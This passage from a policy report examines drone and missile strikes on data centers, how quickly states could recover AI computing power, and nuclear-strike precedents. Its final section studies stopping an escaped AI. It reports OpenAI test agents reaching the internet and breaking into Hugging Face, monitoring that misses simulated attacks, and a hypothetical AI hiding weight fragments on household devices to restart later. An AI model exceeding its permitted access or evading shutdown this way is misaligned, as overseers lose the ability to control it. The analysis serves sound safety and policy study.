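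Many Russian organizations had put their systems on Yandex's machines, so even the first strike disrupted Russian Railways, several large online shops and the state news agency RIA Novosti, among others. A website that tracks outages recorded more than 58,000 complaints in 24 hours.

#### Spare capacity for one lost site

Yandex had prepared to lose one data center, but not several at once. According to BBC News Russian, whose report Meduza summarizes, the company regularly switched off one of its six main sites as a drill and moved the work to the other five.

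Suppose, for simplicity, that all six sites are the same size and that any five can just handle the whole load. If two fail, the remaining four can handle 80% of it, and if three fail, the remaining three can handle 60%. Yandex lost two sites completely and part of another, so its remaining capacity would fall between those figures. The real sites differ in size, though, and Kaluga was the company's largest, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026).

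After the third strike, Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean the service had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to rent machines from its competitors.

Spare machines are also of little use without the data. A customer whose only copy was on a server in Sasovo could not continue on spare machines in another city. Yandex Disk, the company's file storage service, did better because it kept copies of files at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. Even so, some files were unavailable for weeks.

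#### Soot in the cooling air

Fire can harm computers far from the flames. T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, investigated the strikes and attributed much of the damage to the way Yandex cooled its equipment, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex used outside air, which saves electricity in a cold climate. According to T-invariant, this air carried soot and other combustion products into the server racks during the fires, causing short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to six months.

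The explanation is plausible, but Yandex has not publicly confirmed it, and UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet reporting another publication's findings. If it is true, it would help explain why a few drones disabled so much equipment, and the damage at Sasovo would have depended partly on the choice to cool the chips with outside air. The liquid-cooled racks in newer AI data centers do not rely on this method, so soot might harm them less.

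People nearby also breathe the smoke. CEOBS points out that data centers are often in populated areas and that very little research has examined what their fires release. Reporting on the attacks has focused on lost services. The smoke is another argument for Hendrycks's proposal to put AI data centers in remote places, even if an attack kills nobody directly.

### How quickly Yandex recovered

On October 30, less than three weeks after the last of the three strikes, Yandex announced that the main functions of all its services were working again, the Russian technology site iXBT reported. Engineers were still restoring the other functions and the company was assessing the damage. Russia's digital ministry had helped Yandex find other locations for its most important systems.

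The company described the work in more detail at an event on December 2, which the Russian business daily Vedomosti covered. Its engineers first restored people's access to their money, then worked on loans and payment histories. They opened a new availability zone for cloud customers in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. To recover files on Yandex Disk, they rebuilt racks of storage drives and then pieced together fragments of damaged files. By the end of November, 99.99% of the data on Disk was accessible again, and the company knew of no file that had lost all its copies.

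Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data by November 10 and had given up on the remaining 2.84%. Using Yandex's figures for 2025, Meduza estimates that the loss could be about 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said that customers who had used its backup service lost nothing.

The lost data took up as much space as about 50,000 models with a trillion weights each, but a developer with one backup in another city would have lost none of them. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model has a strong reason to keep such a backup.

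Replacing hardware takes longer than restoring services. Experts quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected Yandex to need about six months to replace its damaged equipment. The company got its users back online much sooner by running more work on the surviving machines and finding space elsewhere. It also accepted worse service for a time. For example, taxi drivers took orders by phone and received addresses by text message.

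A large training run would be hard to save with such improvisations, because it needs thousands of good chips in one place for weeks or months. Yandex took three weeks to restore payments and email, and a similar attack would probably delay an AI project for longer. But Yandex put its customers first, and a government that cared most about AI could move surviving chips from email and shopping to its researchers.

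Yandex also changed how it works as it recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company now switches on backups by default and has not disclosed where the new zone is. Yandex told investors that it would spread its infrastructure over more locations. On November 2, Vladimir Putin ordered all commercial data center operators in Russia to keep 10% of their capacity in reserve for essential online services. Barnett and Scher had asked whether a country could keep sabotaging the same rival once each attack had revealed a weakness. Yandex began to fix several of its weaknesses within weeks, although a new attack might still have exposed others.

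Even so, the costs were large. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, and some Russian businesses began looking for data centers in Kazakhstan.

### The three supercomputers

Yandex trained its language models on three supercomputers: Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo, and Galushkin near Vladimir. Both sites shut down completely. Of everything Ukraine hit in October, these supercomputers were the most like the AI projects that Yudkowsky and Hendrycks have in mind.

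For more than two weeks, Yandex did not say what had happened to them. Tom's Hardware thought they were unlikely to have survived, given the size of the fire at Sasovo. T-invariant investigated and reported, according to UA.News, that all three had shut down indefinitely and that Russia would need years to replace their Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions prevent it from buying openly. Other outlets wrote that Ukraine had destroyed all three.

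On October 26, Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying they would train language models again "once brought back online", so they were not running yet. Yandex told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that it would spread them across different sites, and the technology site CNews also reported that they were being set up at new locations.

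Nobody outside Yandex has confirmed that the supercomputers are intact. The company had an obvious motive to say they were, but its claim could be true. The machines may have stood in a part of the building that the fire and smoke did not reach. Or Yandex may have counted a machine as unharmed if most of its chips still worked after cleaning. A new Yandex model trained on the machines, or a new result in the world ranking of supercomputers, would be better evidence than another company statement.

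Whatever condition the supercomputers were in, the strikes interrupted their work for at least 15 days, and probably much longer, since Yandex had to take them apart, transport them and connect them somewhere else. An attack can therefore delay AI training without destroying any chips. But Yandex's account, if true, also shows that a data center's most valuable equipment can be moved after an attack. Ukraine knew where the supercomputers were on October 8, but by the end of the month it may not have known where any of them were.

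That would make a halt harder for a government to enforce, because three modest clusters in existing buildings would be much harder to spot than one large new site. If the first strike fails to destroy the chips, the attacker may have to search for them again, this time in less visible places and with the owner on guard.

The Yandex machines are too small to produce a leading model. Chervonenkis was the 19th most powerful computer in the world in 2021 and had fallen to 101st by the time of the attacks. Its theoretical peak is about 29 petaflops, or 29 quadrillion calculations per second, at the high precision that scientists use. Its A100 chips can do the less precise arithmetic of AI training up to 16 times as fast. At 40% of that higher speed, it would need about 17 years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly what a recent leading model took. But it would need only about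 two months to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, the level that MIRI's draft treaty would forbid, so there could be reason to hide such a machine, and to search for it, under a strict ban.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have almost no effect on the worldwide race, because Russia was already far behind. One Russian university puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China. Martin wrote ten days before Yandex announced that the supercomputers had survived. If they did survive, the setback to Russia may be smaller than he expected.

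### MiroHost's spare capacity abroad

One of the first sites Russia hit on September 23 was a Kyiv data center belonging to MiroHost, a Ukrainian web hosting company. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Scientific American that he drove there after the attack and found a column of black smoke, police and fire engines (Stokel-Walker, 2026). His staff had been in a shelter elsewhere.

The attack destroyed the site but affected only about one customer in twenty. MiroHost had expected such an attack and had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over the site's work. These backups had protection that a second building in Ukraine would have lacked, because a Russian strike on them would have been an attack on NATO members.

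Preparing for an attack cost money. Olshansky said that MiroHost had in effect doubled its available capacity to do so. Doug Madory, who studies internet outages at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that cloud providers already let customers spread their work over several parts of the world, but that many don't because it is expensive and complicated. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had a similar choice before March, and those who had kept no copy outside the region suffered for it later.

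MiroHost's method suits websites, which can run on almost any server. An AI developer could copy its weights and code to another country just as easily, but keeping a second set of chips in reserve would be far harder. A duplicate of OpenAI's Abilene site would cost about another $32 billion and earn nothing while idle. A developer with two sites would more likely use both all the time, so losing one would slow its work. It would also need a foreign government's permission to build the second site. Poland willingly hosted Ukrainian websites, but few countries would volunteer to host an AI project that the United States and China had agreed to bomb.

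Some strikes caused no visible disruption. Early on October 18, a drone struck a data center near St. Petersburg belonging to VK, Russia's largest social media company, which said its services continued as normal. Vedomosti repeated the statement but gave no evidence of how serious the damage was, so VK may have had good backups, or the drone may have done little harm. Four days earlier, a drone had hit a data center in the Saratov region that Sberbank was still building, so there was no service to interrupt.

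### Larger and better defended sites

The attacks leave little doubt that ordinary commercial data centers are vulnerable from the air. Their owners built them to keep out thieves and survive power cuts. The AWS sites had fences, cameras and guards, none of which can stop a drone. Yandex's user agreement did not mention drones until October 11, when the company added them to the events for which it accepts no liability. Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone.

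Nobody has tried to disable a giant AI campus, so it is unclear whether that would be as easy as disabling the data centers struck so far. Damage to a single building may matter less at a site with a dozen of them, or more if all the buildings depend on the same power supply or are working on the same training run. The Gulf strikes offer some support for the second possibility, since AWS lost a zone in Bahrain without a direct hit. But AWS was serving many separate customers there, and no published case involves an attack on thousands of chips while they were training one large model.

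The published accounts also give very little information about what protected the AWS and Yandex sites from drones, or how many drones the defenders shot down. They describe the attacks that got through, and a drone that crashed on its way to a data center would probably not appear in any count. The record therefore makes success look more common than it was. A government that had spent tens of billions of dollars on an AI campus and expected an attack could surround it with interceptors, as the UAE is reportedly planning to do. Martin told Stokel-Walker that big countries like the United States and China can also build far from any likely war.

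Iran and Ukraine were also limited as attackers. They used drones, data centers were one target among many, and neither country had much reason to make sure that every machine inside was beyond repair. A coalition of great powers trying to stop a single project could use heavier weapons and strike again the next night if the first attack fell short. It would very likely do more lasting damage than Ukraine did to Yandex if the target country had weak air defenses. China and the United States have the best defenses in the world, and the Gulf and Yandex cases are a poor guide to how much of an attack on either would get through.

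## Would a strike stop a state's AI project?

A strike can destroy a data center but delay the AI project only briefly if the state that owns it has other chips. The length of the delay depends on how much computing power the state loses and how quickly it can replace it.

### The largest campuses in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's public database covered 99 AI data centers. Their computing hardware could draw 15.7 gigawatts, or about 20.4 with cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand. During that month, xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle as the largest site. The table measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

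| Site | Main users | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The five largest sites hold 28% of the power capacity in the database, but a much smaller share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled that year. If the stock kept growing at close to that pace, it reached perhaps 50 million by late November 2026. Colossus 2 would then have had about 3% of the total, and the five largest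 sites about 10%.

Data centers are getting bigger, and Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, but the world's stock of chips has grown almost as fast. The largest site's share of the total has therefore stayed at around 2 or 3%, and a strike on it would matter about as much as it would have a year earlier.

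A single company's computing power is also spread beyond its best-known site. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, it had around 6 million by late 2026, and its Abilene site had about a sixth of that. Epoch AI warns that its figures for individual developers are more tentative than its other work, so Abilene's true share could easily be a tenth or a quarter.

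Much less is publicly known about China's data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a $6.4 billion site in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. Epoch AI may be missing many Chinese sites, because it relies on open sources and most of the facilities it tracks are American. Public data don't show whether China's AI computing power is in a few places or hundreds.

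A government that lost its AI chips in a strike could also take chips from other users. The five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran social media feeds, smaller models, cloud services and the like. If a strike destroyed a national AI project that used a fifth of the country's chips, the government could replace them by taking a quarter of those left. In the United States, it would need to deal with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips would lack the fast connections that a large training run needs, but a determined state would probably recover much of its loss in weeks or months. To prevent that, the attacker would have to destroy a large part of the country's computing industry.

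### Ways to blunt a strike

Air defenses are the quickest protection to add. A rich state already has systems protecting its capital and air bases, and it could move some to a data center. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations contrasts data centers, which can't be moved, with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. A major military power can now defend two or three vital sites, but defending dozens would leave cities and troops with less protection. Interceptors also don't stop cyberattacks or sabotage by staff.

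Putting the chips underground is harder, mostly because of heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a buried Colossus 2 would have to get rid of more than 1,200 megawatts through equipment on the surface or with a great deal of cold water. Iran's Fordow plant, which enriches uranium inside a mountain, needs a tiny fraction of that cooling. Companies run ordinary data centers underground, including one in a former mine at Lefdal in Norway that uses cold water from a fjord. No company or government is known to have built a gigawatt AI campus that way, and the UAE is reportedly still only discussing whether to put its most sensitive facilities inside mountains. A state could probably bury a cluster of some tens of megawatts today if it accepted the cost. The power supply and cooling would still be exposed, so an attack might stop the work without harming the chips, which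 would be a good outcome for a state that can buy new cooling equipment but not new chips.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Usually, each group of chips processes different text, calculates how the model's weights should change, and shares the result with the other groups before the next step, seconds later. For a model with a trillion weights, these changes take up about two terabytes, and a link that carries one terabit per second would need 16 seconds to send them to another city. That is far too long to wait after every step, but if each site worked alone for ten minutes before sharing, the wait would add less than 3% to the training time. The sites' versions of the model diverge in the meantime, so training may need more computation to reach the same quality.

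Some training across multiple data centers is already routine. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they can share a training run. China may have gone further. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that opened in December 2025, connects 40 cities, and is said to be 98% as efficient as a single data center. But Introl is a vendor repeating a claim, and a leading model trained on the network would be much better evidence.

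Most AI research doesn't need a giant site. The final training run may use only a small part of a developer's research computing, and many of the experiments that make up the rest could run in separate places. For a developer with several large sites, dispersing the work is probably the most practical structural protection now. Dispersal also makes a project harder to find. Epoch AI says data centers using less than 100 megawatts are harder to identify, and a one-gigawatt project could be split into 20 sites of 50 megawatts each.

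A stockpile of spare chips would be easy to hide but expensive to keep. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so a buyer who waited two years would get about 2.2 times as much for the same money. Companies short of computing power have little reason to leave chips in a warehouse, but a government might pay for a reserve, as many do for oil. The United States could start one now. China has too few chips for its current needs, so holding some in reserve would slow the project they were meant to protect. To use the spares, their owner would also need a building with power and cooling.

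Storing copies of the weights elsewhere is by far the easiest precaution, and any developer can take it today. If the developer also copied its code, data and partly trained versions, a strike during a training run would destroy only the progress since the last copy, perhaps a few hours' worth, although the developer would need chips to resume. The state could also keep using its best finished model on the surviving machines, including to help its researchers. But extra copies would give spies more chances to steal them.

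### How long the delay would be

A short calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose a strike destroys a fraction *f* of a state's AI computing power, and the remainder grows *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the state has (1 − *f*)*g*<sup>*t*</sup> times what it had before the strike. It has recovered when that equals 1, which happens at

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The state also stays *t* years behind its original schedule, because its computing power would have kept growing without the strike.

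If computing power grows fivefold a year (*g* = 5), losing half of it delays the project by about 5 months, and losing nine tenths delays it by about 17. If better algorithms also triple what each chip can do every year, *g* rises to 15 and the delays fall to about 3 and 10 months. A very long delay requires almost total destruction, since even losing 99% of computing power at *g* = 5 means a delay of less than three years.

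Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. But part of that growth comes from developers training for longer, or using more of their chips on one run. After a strike, a state would have to rebuild its stock of chips, and stocks have grown more slowly, by about four times a year at OpenAI and three times worldwide. At threefold growth, the same losses would take about 8 and 25 months to make up.

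Sales of new AI computing power have risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and growth may slow further. Epoch AI sees some signs of another slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If a state's computing power only doubled each year, losing half of it would set the state back a full year, and losing nine tenths would set it back more than three. The same damage therefore causes a longer delay when growth is slower.

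The effect of better algorithms is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year, so a factor of three is reasonable and perhaps a little cautious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, but its results run from 1 (no progress) to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly an existing ability can be matched with less computation. Its highest figure depends on weights its author chose subjectively. If 60 were right and the stock of chips tripled each year, a state could lose nine tenths of its chips and be only about five months behind.

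These estimates come from an industry with plenty of chips. A state that had just lost most of its own might improve its algorithms more slowly, because testing new ideas takes computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some advances help large training runs far more than small ones. At small scales, a decade of progress could amount to a factor of only 20, while a well-known estimate for large models is 22,000. A project that lost nine tenths of its chips would still be working at a scale far above those small ones, so it would probably keep most of the benefit. It could also learn from research published in other countries, unless a worldwide halt had restricted it.

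#### If new chips keep arriving, or stop

A wealthy state buys its chips from factories, and a strike on its data centers leaves those factories intact. Under the formula, however, a state that loses nine tenths of its chips also adds new ones at a tenth of the old rate. This weakness matters more than the exact growth rate. Suppose that a state's stock would have tripled within a year, that a strike destroys nine tenths of it, and that every chip on order still arrives. The state would regain its old level in seven months, instead of 25 under the formula. A year after the strike, it would be only about four months behind its original schedule.

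That is close to the best case, because the state also needs a data center to house the new chips. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to 3.6 years. A state with half-finished buildings elsewhere, or with cloud companies it could order to make room, would recover much faster than one that had to build from scratch.

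A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Any wait before a state's computing power starts growing again adds to the delay. With fivefold growth and no improvement in algorithms, losing half its computing power would set a state back 11 months instead of 5 if it then went six months without deliveries. A lasting shortage reduces *g* itself. The bottom rows of the table assume that a state under an embargo can increase its computing power by only half each year.

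| Growth a year | Delay after losing half | Delay after losing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power × 5 | 5 months | 17 months |
| Computing power × 5, algorithms × 3 | 3 months | 10 months |
| Computing power × 3 | 8 months | 25 months |
| Computing power × 3, algorithms × 3 | 4 months | 13 months |
| Computing power × 1.5 | 21 months | 68 months |
| Computing power × 1.5, algorithms × 3 | 6 months | 18 months |

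China would face such a shortage if it lost many of its imported chips. Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, doesn't have enough of the fast memory these chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which gives it an advantage of roughly 200 to one in total computing power. Epoch expects the advantage to be about 100 to one by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The effect of a strike on China would therefore depend heavily on whether the United States was still selling it chips.

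Destroying one famous site would achieve much less than any row of the table suggests. If Abilene is a sixth of OpenAI's computing power and the rest grows fourfold a year, losing it would set the company back by about seven weeks, even if its algorithms did not improve. A poorer state with a single large site and no way to import chips could lose years. Strikes would therefore work best against the countries least likely to reach superintelligence first. That makes them more useful to a coalition enforcing a halt on a small outsider than to MAIM, which needs the United States and China to be able to stop each other.

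### What happened after attacks on nuclear programs

Nuclear programs are the closest precedent, since governments have tried to stop them with bombs and cyberattacks. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys cases in which states bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and notes that such attacks are relatively rare. The few that took place are not a random sample, because governments tend to attack when they expect to succeed.

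#### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had helped Iraq build and that was not yet running. The UN Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and never got a bomb, and for years many people regarded the strike as a clear success. According to a passage quoted on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva, the strike ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out".

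The strike did not end Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions. Iraq went on to work in secret on enriching uranium, a different way to make the material for a bomb. UN inspectors dismantled the program after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Scholars disagree about whether the strike at least gained time. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused a substantial delay. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and Iraq would have had trouble hiding production from the foreign technicians and inspectors who visited the site. He also thinks the attack may have made Saddam more determined to get nuclear weapons.

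Drawing on Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 attack on the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but also led it to start a covert weapons program. The program was badly run, yet ten years later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

The dispute is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. If Saddam was going to seek a bomb anyway, the strike closed off one way of getting it and probably delayed him by some years. If he had not yet committed himself, the strike helped bring about the weapons effort it was meant to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favors the second possibility, though a ruler without a formal weapons program may still intend to start one later. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, treats Osirak as a warning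 about miscalculation.

#### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. It did not retaliate, and no second reactor is publicly known.

An opinion piece, *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), says the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. Syria may have kept its ambitions, but it made no known progress toward a bomb afterward, and from 2011 its government was fighting a civil war. Of the four cases, Syria is the best evidence that a single strike can stop a program. It had one important site, depended on foreigners to build it, and could not easily replace it.

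#### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' instruments showed normal readings. Outside experts estimate it destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and within a few years it had many more than before.

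Stuxnet killed nobody, and Iran took a long time to understand what was happening, which is what supporters of MAIM would hope for from covert sabotage. But Stuxnet broke only about a ninth of the machines. Under the formula, a loss of that size would cause a short delay, unless the confusion delayed the engineers more than the broken machines did.

#### Iran, 2025

In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. The United States then struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with some of its heaviest bombs. An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked to the press, put the setback to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. The Pentagon later estimated it at up to two years.

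Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The strikes had damaged buildings and centrifuges, but the uranium was the most valuable material, and it was small enough to move. The first strikes may have gained some time, but eight months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

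The same opinion piece warned that the Israeli attack might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. It appeared four days after the first strikes, so it is a prediction rather than evidence of what Iran did. The prediction is consistent with the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, which concludes that a limited preventive attack may halt a program temporarily but can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It considers states with advanced nuclear capabilities the most likely to intensify their efforts.

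### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A one-year delay is modest for a weapons program that takes a decade, but it could decide which country gets superintelligence first, because rival AI developers may be only six months apart. A short delay may therefore be enough for a government that wants to win, while a government that wants nobody to build superintelligence benefits only if diplomats or inspectors achieve something in that time.

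A state should also find it easier in some ways to recover from a strike on an AI project than from one on a nuclear program. It can keep copies of its model weights, which it can't do with enriched uranium. Businesses also buy AI chips by the million for ordinary work, while bomb-grade uranium has no legal market. A state that lost its AI project could therefore rebuild it with machines already running inside its borders, an option Iraq didn't have when it lost its reactor.

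Iran built its own centrifuges, so it could make more after each attack. Most countries could not do the same with leading AI chips, which very few companies can manufacture. If those companies' governments agreed to cut off a state's supply after a strike, its AI project might never recover, much as Syria never replaced its reactor. Without such an agreement, a rich state could order more chips the next day.

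A country might also react differently to an attack on its AI project than Iraq did to the loss of Osirak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when one country races to build AGI, others become more likely to race too. A strike could also push the victim to race, because it would show that its enemies think AI will decide who holds power. But a victim that mainly wanted protection from another strike might prefer nuclear weapons, which are a proven deterrent, to an AI project that had not prevented the first.

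A secret AI program would be harder to run than Iraq's secret enrichment program if it needed a gigawatt of electricity. It would be easier if better algorithms had reduced the requirement to a few thousand chips, which could be anywhere with a good power supply. Delays as long as those in the table's last two rows would require both a strike and an embargo, because an embargo alone would leave the state's existing chips running and a strike alone would not stop it from buying new ones. The attacker would also have to find most of the chips.

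## Would destruction stop an AI that has escaped control?

An AI model is a file that can be stored and run in many places, so destroying a data center stops only the copies running inside it. This ends the danger only if the AI runs nowhere else and nobody can start a stored copy later. A state that loses nine tenths of its AI chips needs months or years to replace them, but an escaped AI that loses nine tenths of its copies may recover much sooner if the remaining copies can reach other machines.

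Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks emergency measures by the harm they do to everyone else. The mildest class disrupts one data center at most. The next shuts down whole cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most severe cuts off electricity or industrial production. He expects few incidents to call for closing just two or three data centers, because an AI that has spread beyond one is probably in many places.

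### Confined to one site

An AI confined to one site is the easiest to stop, because a willing operator can cut the power. Cutting the power also preserves the site's records, which a bomb might destroy and which investigators need in order to find out whether the AI sent a copy elsewhere. Bombing has an advantage only if the operator refuses to act, or if the operator has lost control of the site and nobody can get in to disconnect the power.

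A power cut and a strike both interrupt service for a data center's other users, but they can return soon after a power cut, while a strike may keep them out for months. Their machines may also far outnumber those running the AI. An AI using 1,000 H100s' worth of chips at Colossus 2 would use less than 0.1% of the site's computing power.

### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

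On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, investigators compared findings with Hugging Face and realized that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the test and cut off network access. By July 23, it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked up their weights. On July 29, it shut down one more version that it had missed.

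OpenAI didn't need force because the models were running on its own machines and its staff could still turn them off. But the agents had been online for 11 days before the alert. They may not have been able to copy themselves in that time, because an agent doesn't normally have access to its own weights. An AI that did have access could transfer a trillion weights in less than half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

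OpenAI attributes the break-in to the agents' attempts to solve the test. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted in Ortutay's *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, and blames lax security. If so, the incident is weak evidence of how an AI trying to survive would behave. It is better evidence of how well operators detect and respond to problems, since OpenAI took six extra days to find a version running on its own machines, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had failed to act on several earlier signs.

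OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause any activity its monitoring flags as dangerous unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But monitoring can miss attacks. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

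### Copied to a few known sites

If the AI is running at several known sites, all of them have to stop at about the same time, or the surviving copies may spread before the next attempt. Suppose there are ten sites and each attack independently has a 95% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. The list of sites also has to be complete. If investigators are 80% sure that it is, even ten successful attacks have only an 80% chance of ending the danger.

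Coordinated power cuts have the same weakness, but they are easier to repeat, and a government can more readily accept a power cut on its own territory than a foreign missile strike. The first choice would therefore be to ask each operator or host government to shut its site down. A strike might be useful against a site whose operator or government refused, provided the other sites had already been shut down.

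The harm to other users rises faster than the number of sites closed, because customers often keep their backups in another region of the same cloud. If both regions close, they lose their backups too. This happened to some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf when several availability zones failed together. In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices around the world. Ortutay cites it as a sign of how much depends on a few providers. The company was trying to fix that failure, whereas a deliberate shutdown would have to continue until engineers had checked the machines for copies of the AI.

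### Spread over many unknown machines

Missiles are close to useless against machines that nobody has found. Even if an attack destroyed 99% of the 100,000 machines an AI was running on, the remaining copies could be back on 100,000 machines within a week by doubling in number every day.

Some copies might not be running. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments relax their emergency measures. This is speculative, but it shows why he distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it. If authorities reconnected everything before removing the last copies, they could face the same emergency again. The safest course would be to leave the networks off or replace the equipment, but he doubts any government would do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

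#### RAND's study of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer left out strikes on data centers and power plants because, on a first look, they seemed hard to carry out globally. He complained in a Vox article, Joshua Keating's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), that people put forward "wild options as viable possibilities".

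The most destructive option he considers is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. In 1962, Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space, knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away.

The strongest electromagnetic pulses reach about 50,000 volts per meter. That would put 500 volts across a one-centimeter wire, which could permanently damage small components. Devices connected to long cables are more vulnerable because the cables pick up more energy. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, and many modern electronics have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse could therefore spare the chips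 that the AI runs on while destroying equipment that people need.

The pulse could still stop those chips by damaging the power grid. A slower part of it can cause catastrophic damage to the equipment that transmits and distributes electricity. Vermeer treats this mainly as harm to civilians, though he notes that future studies could consider it as a way to cut off an AI's electricity.

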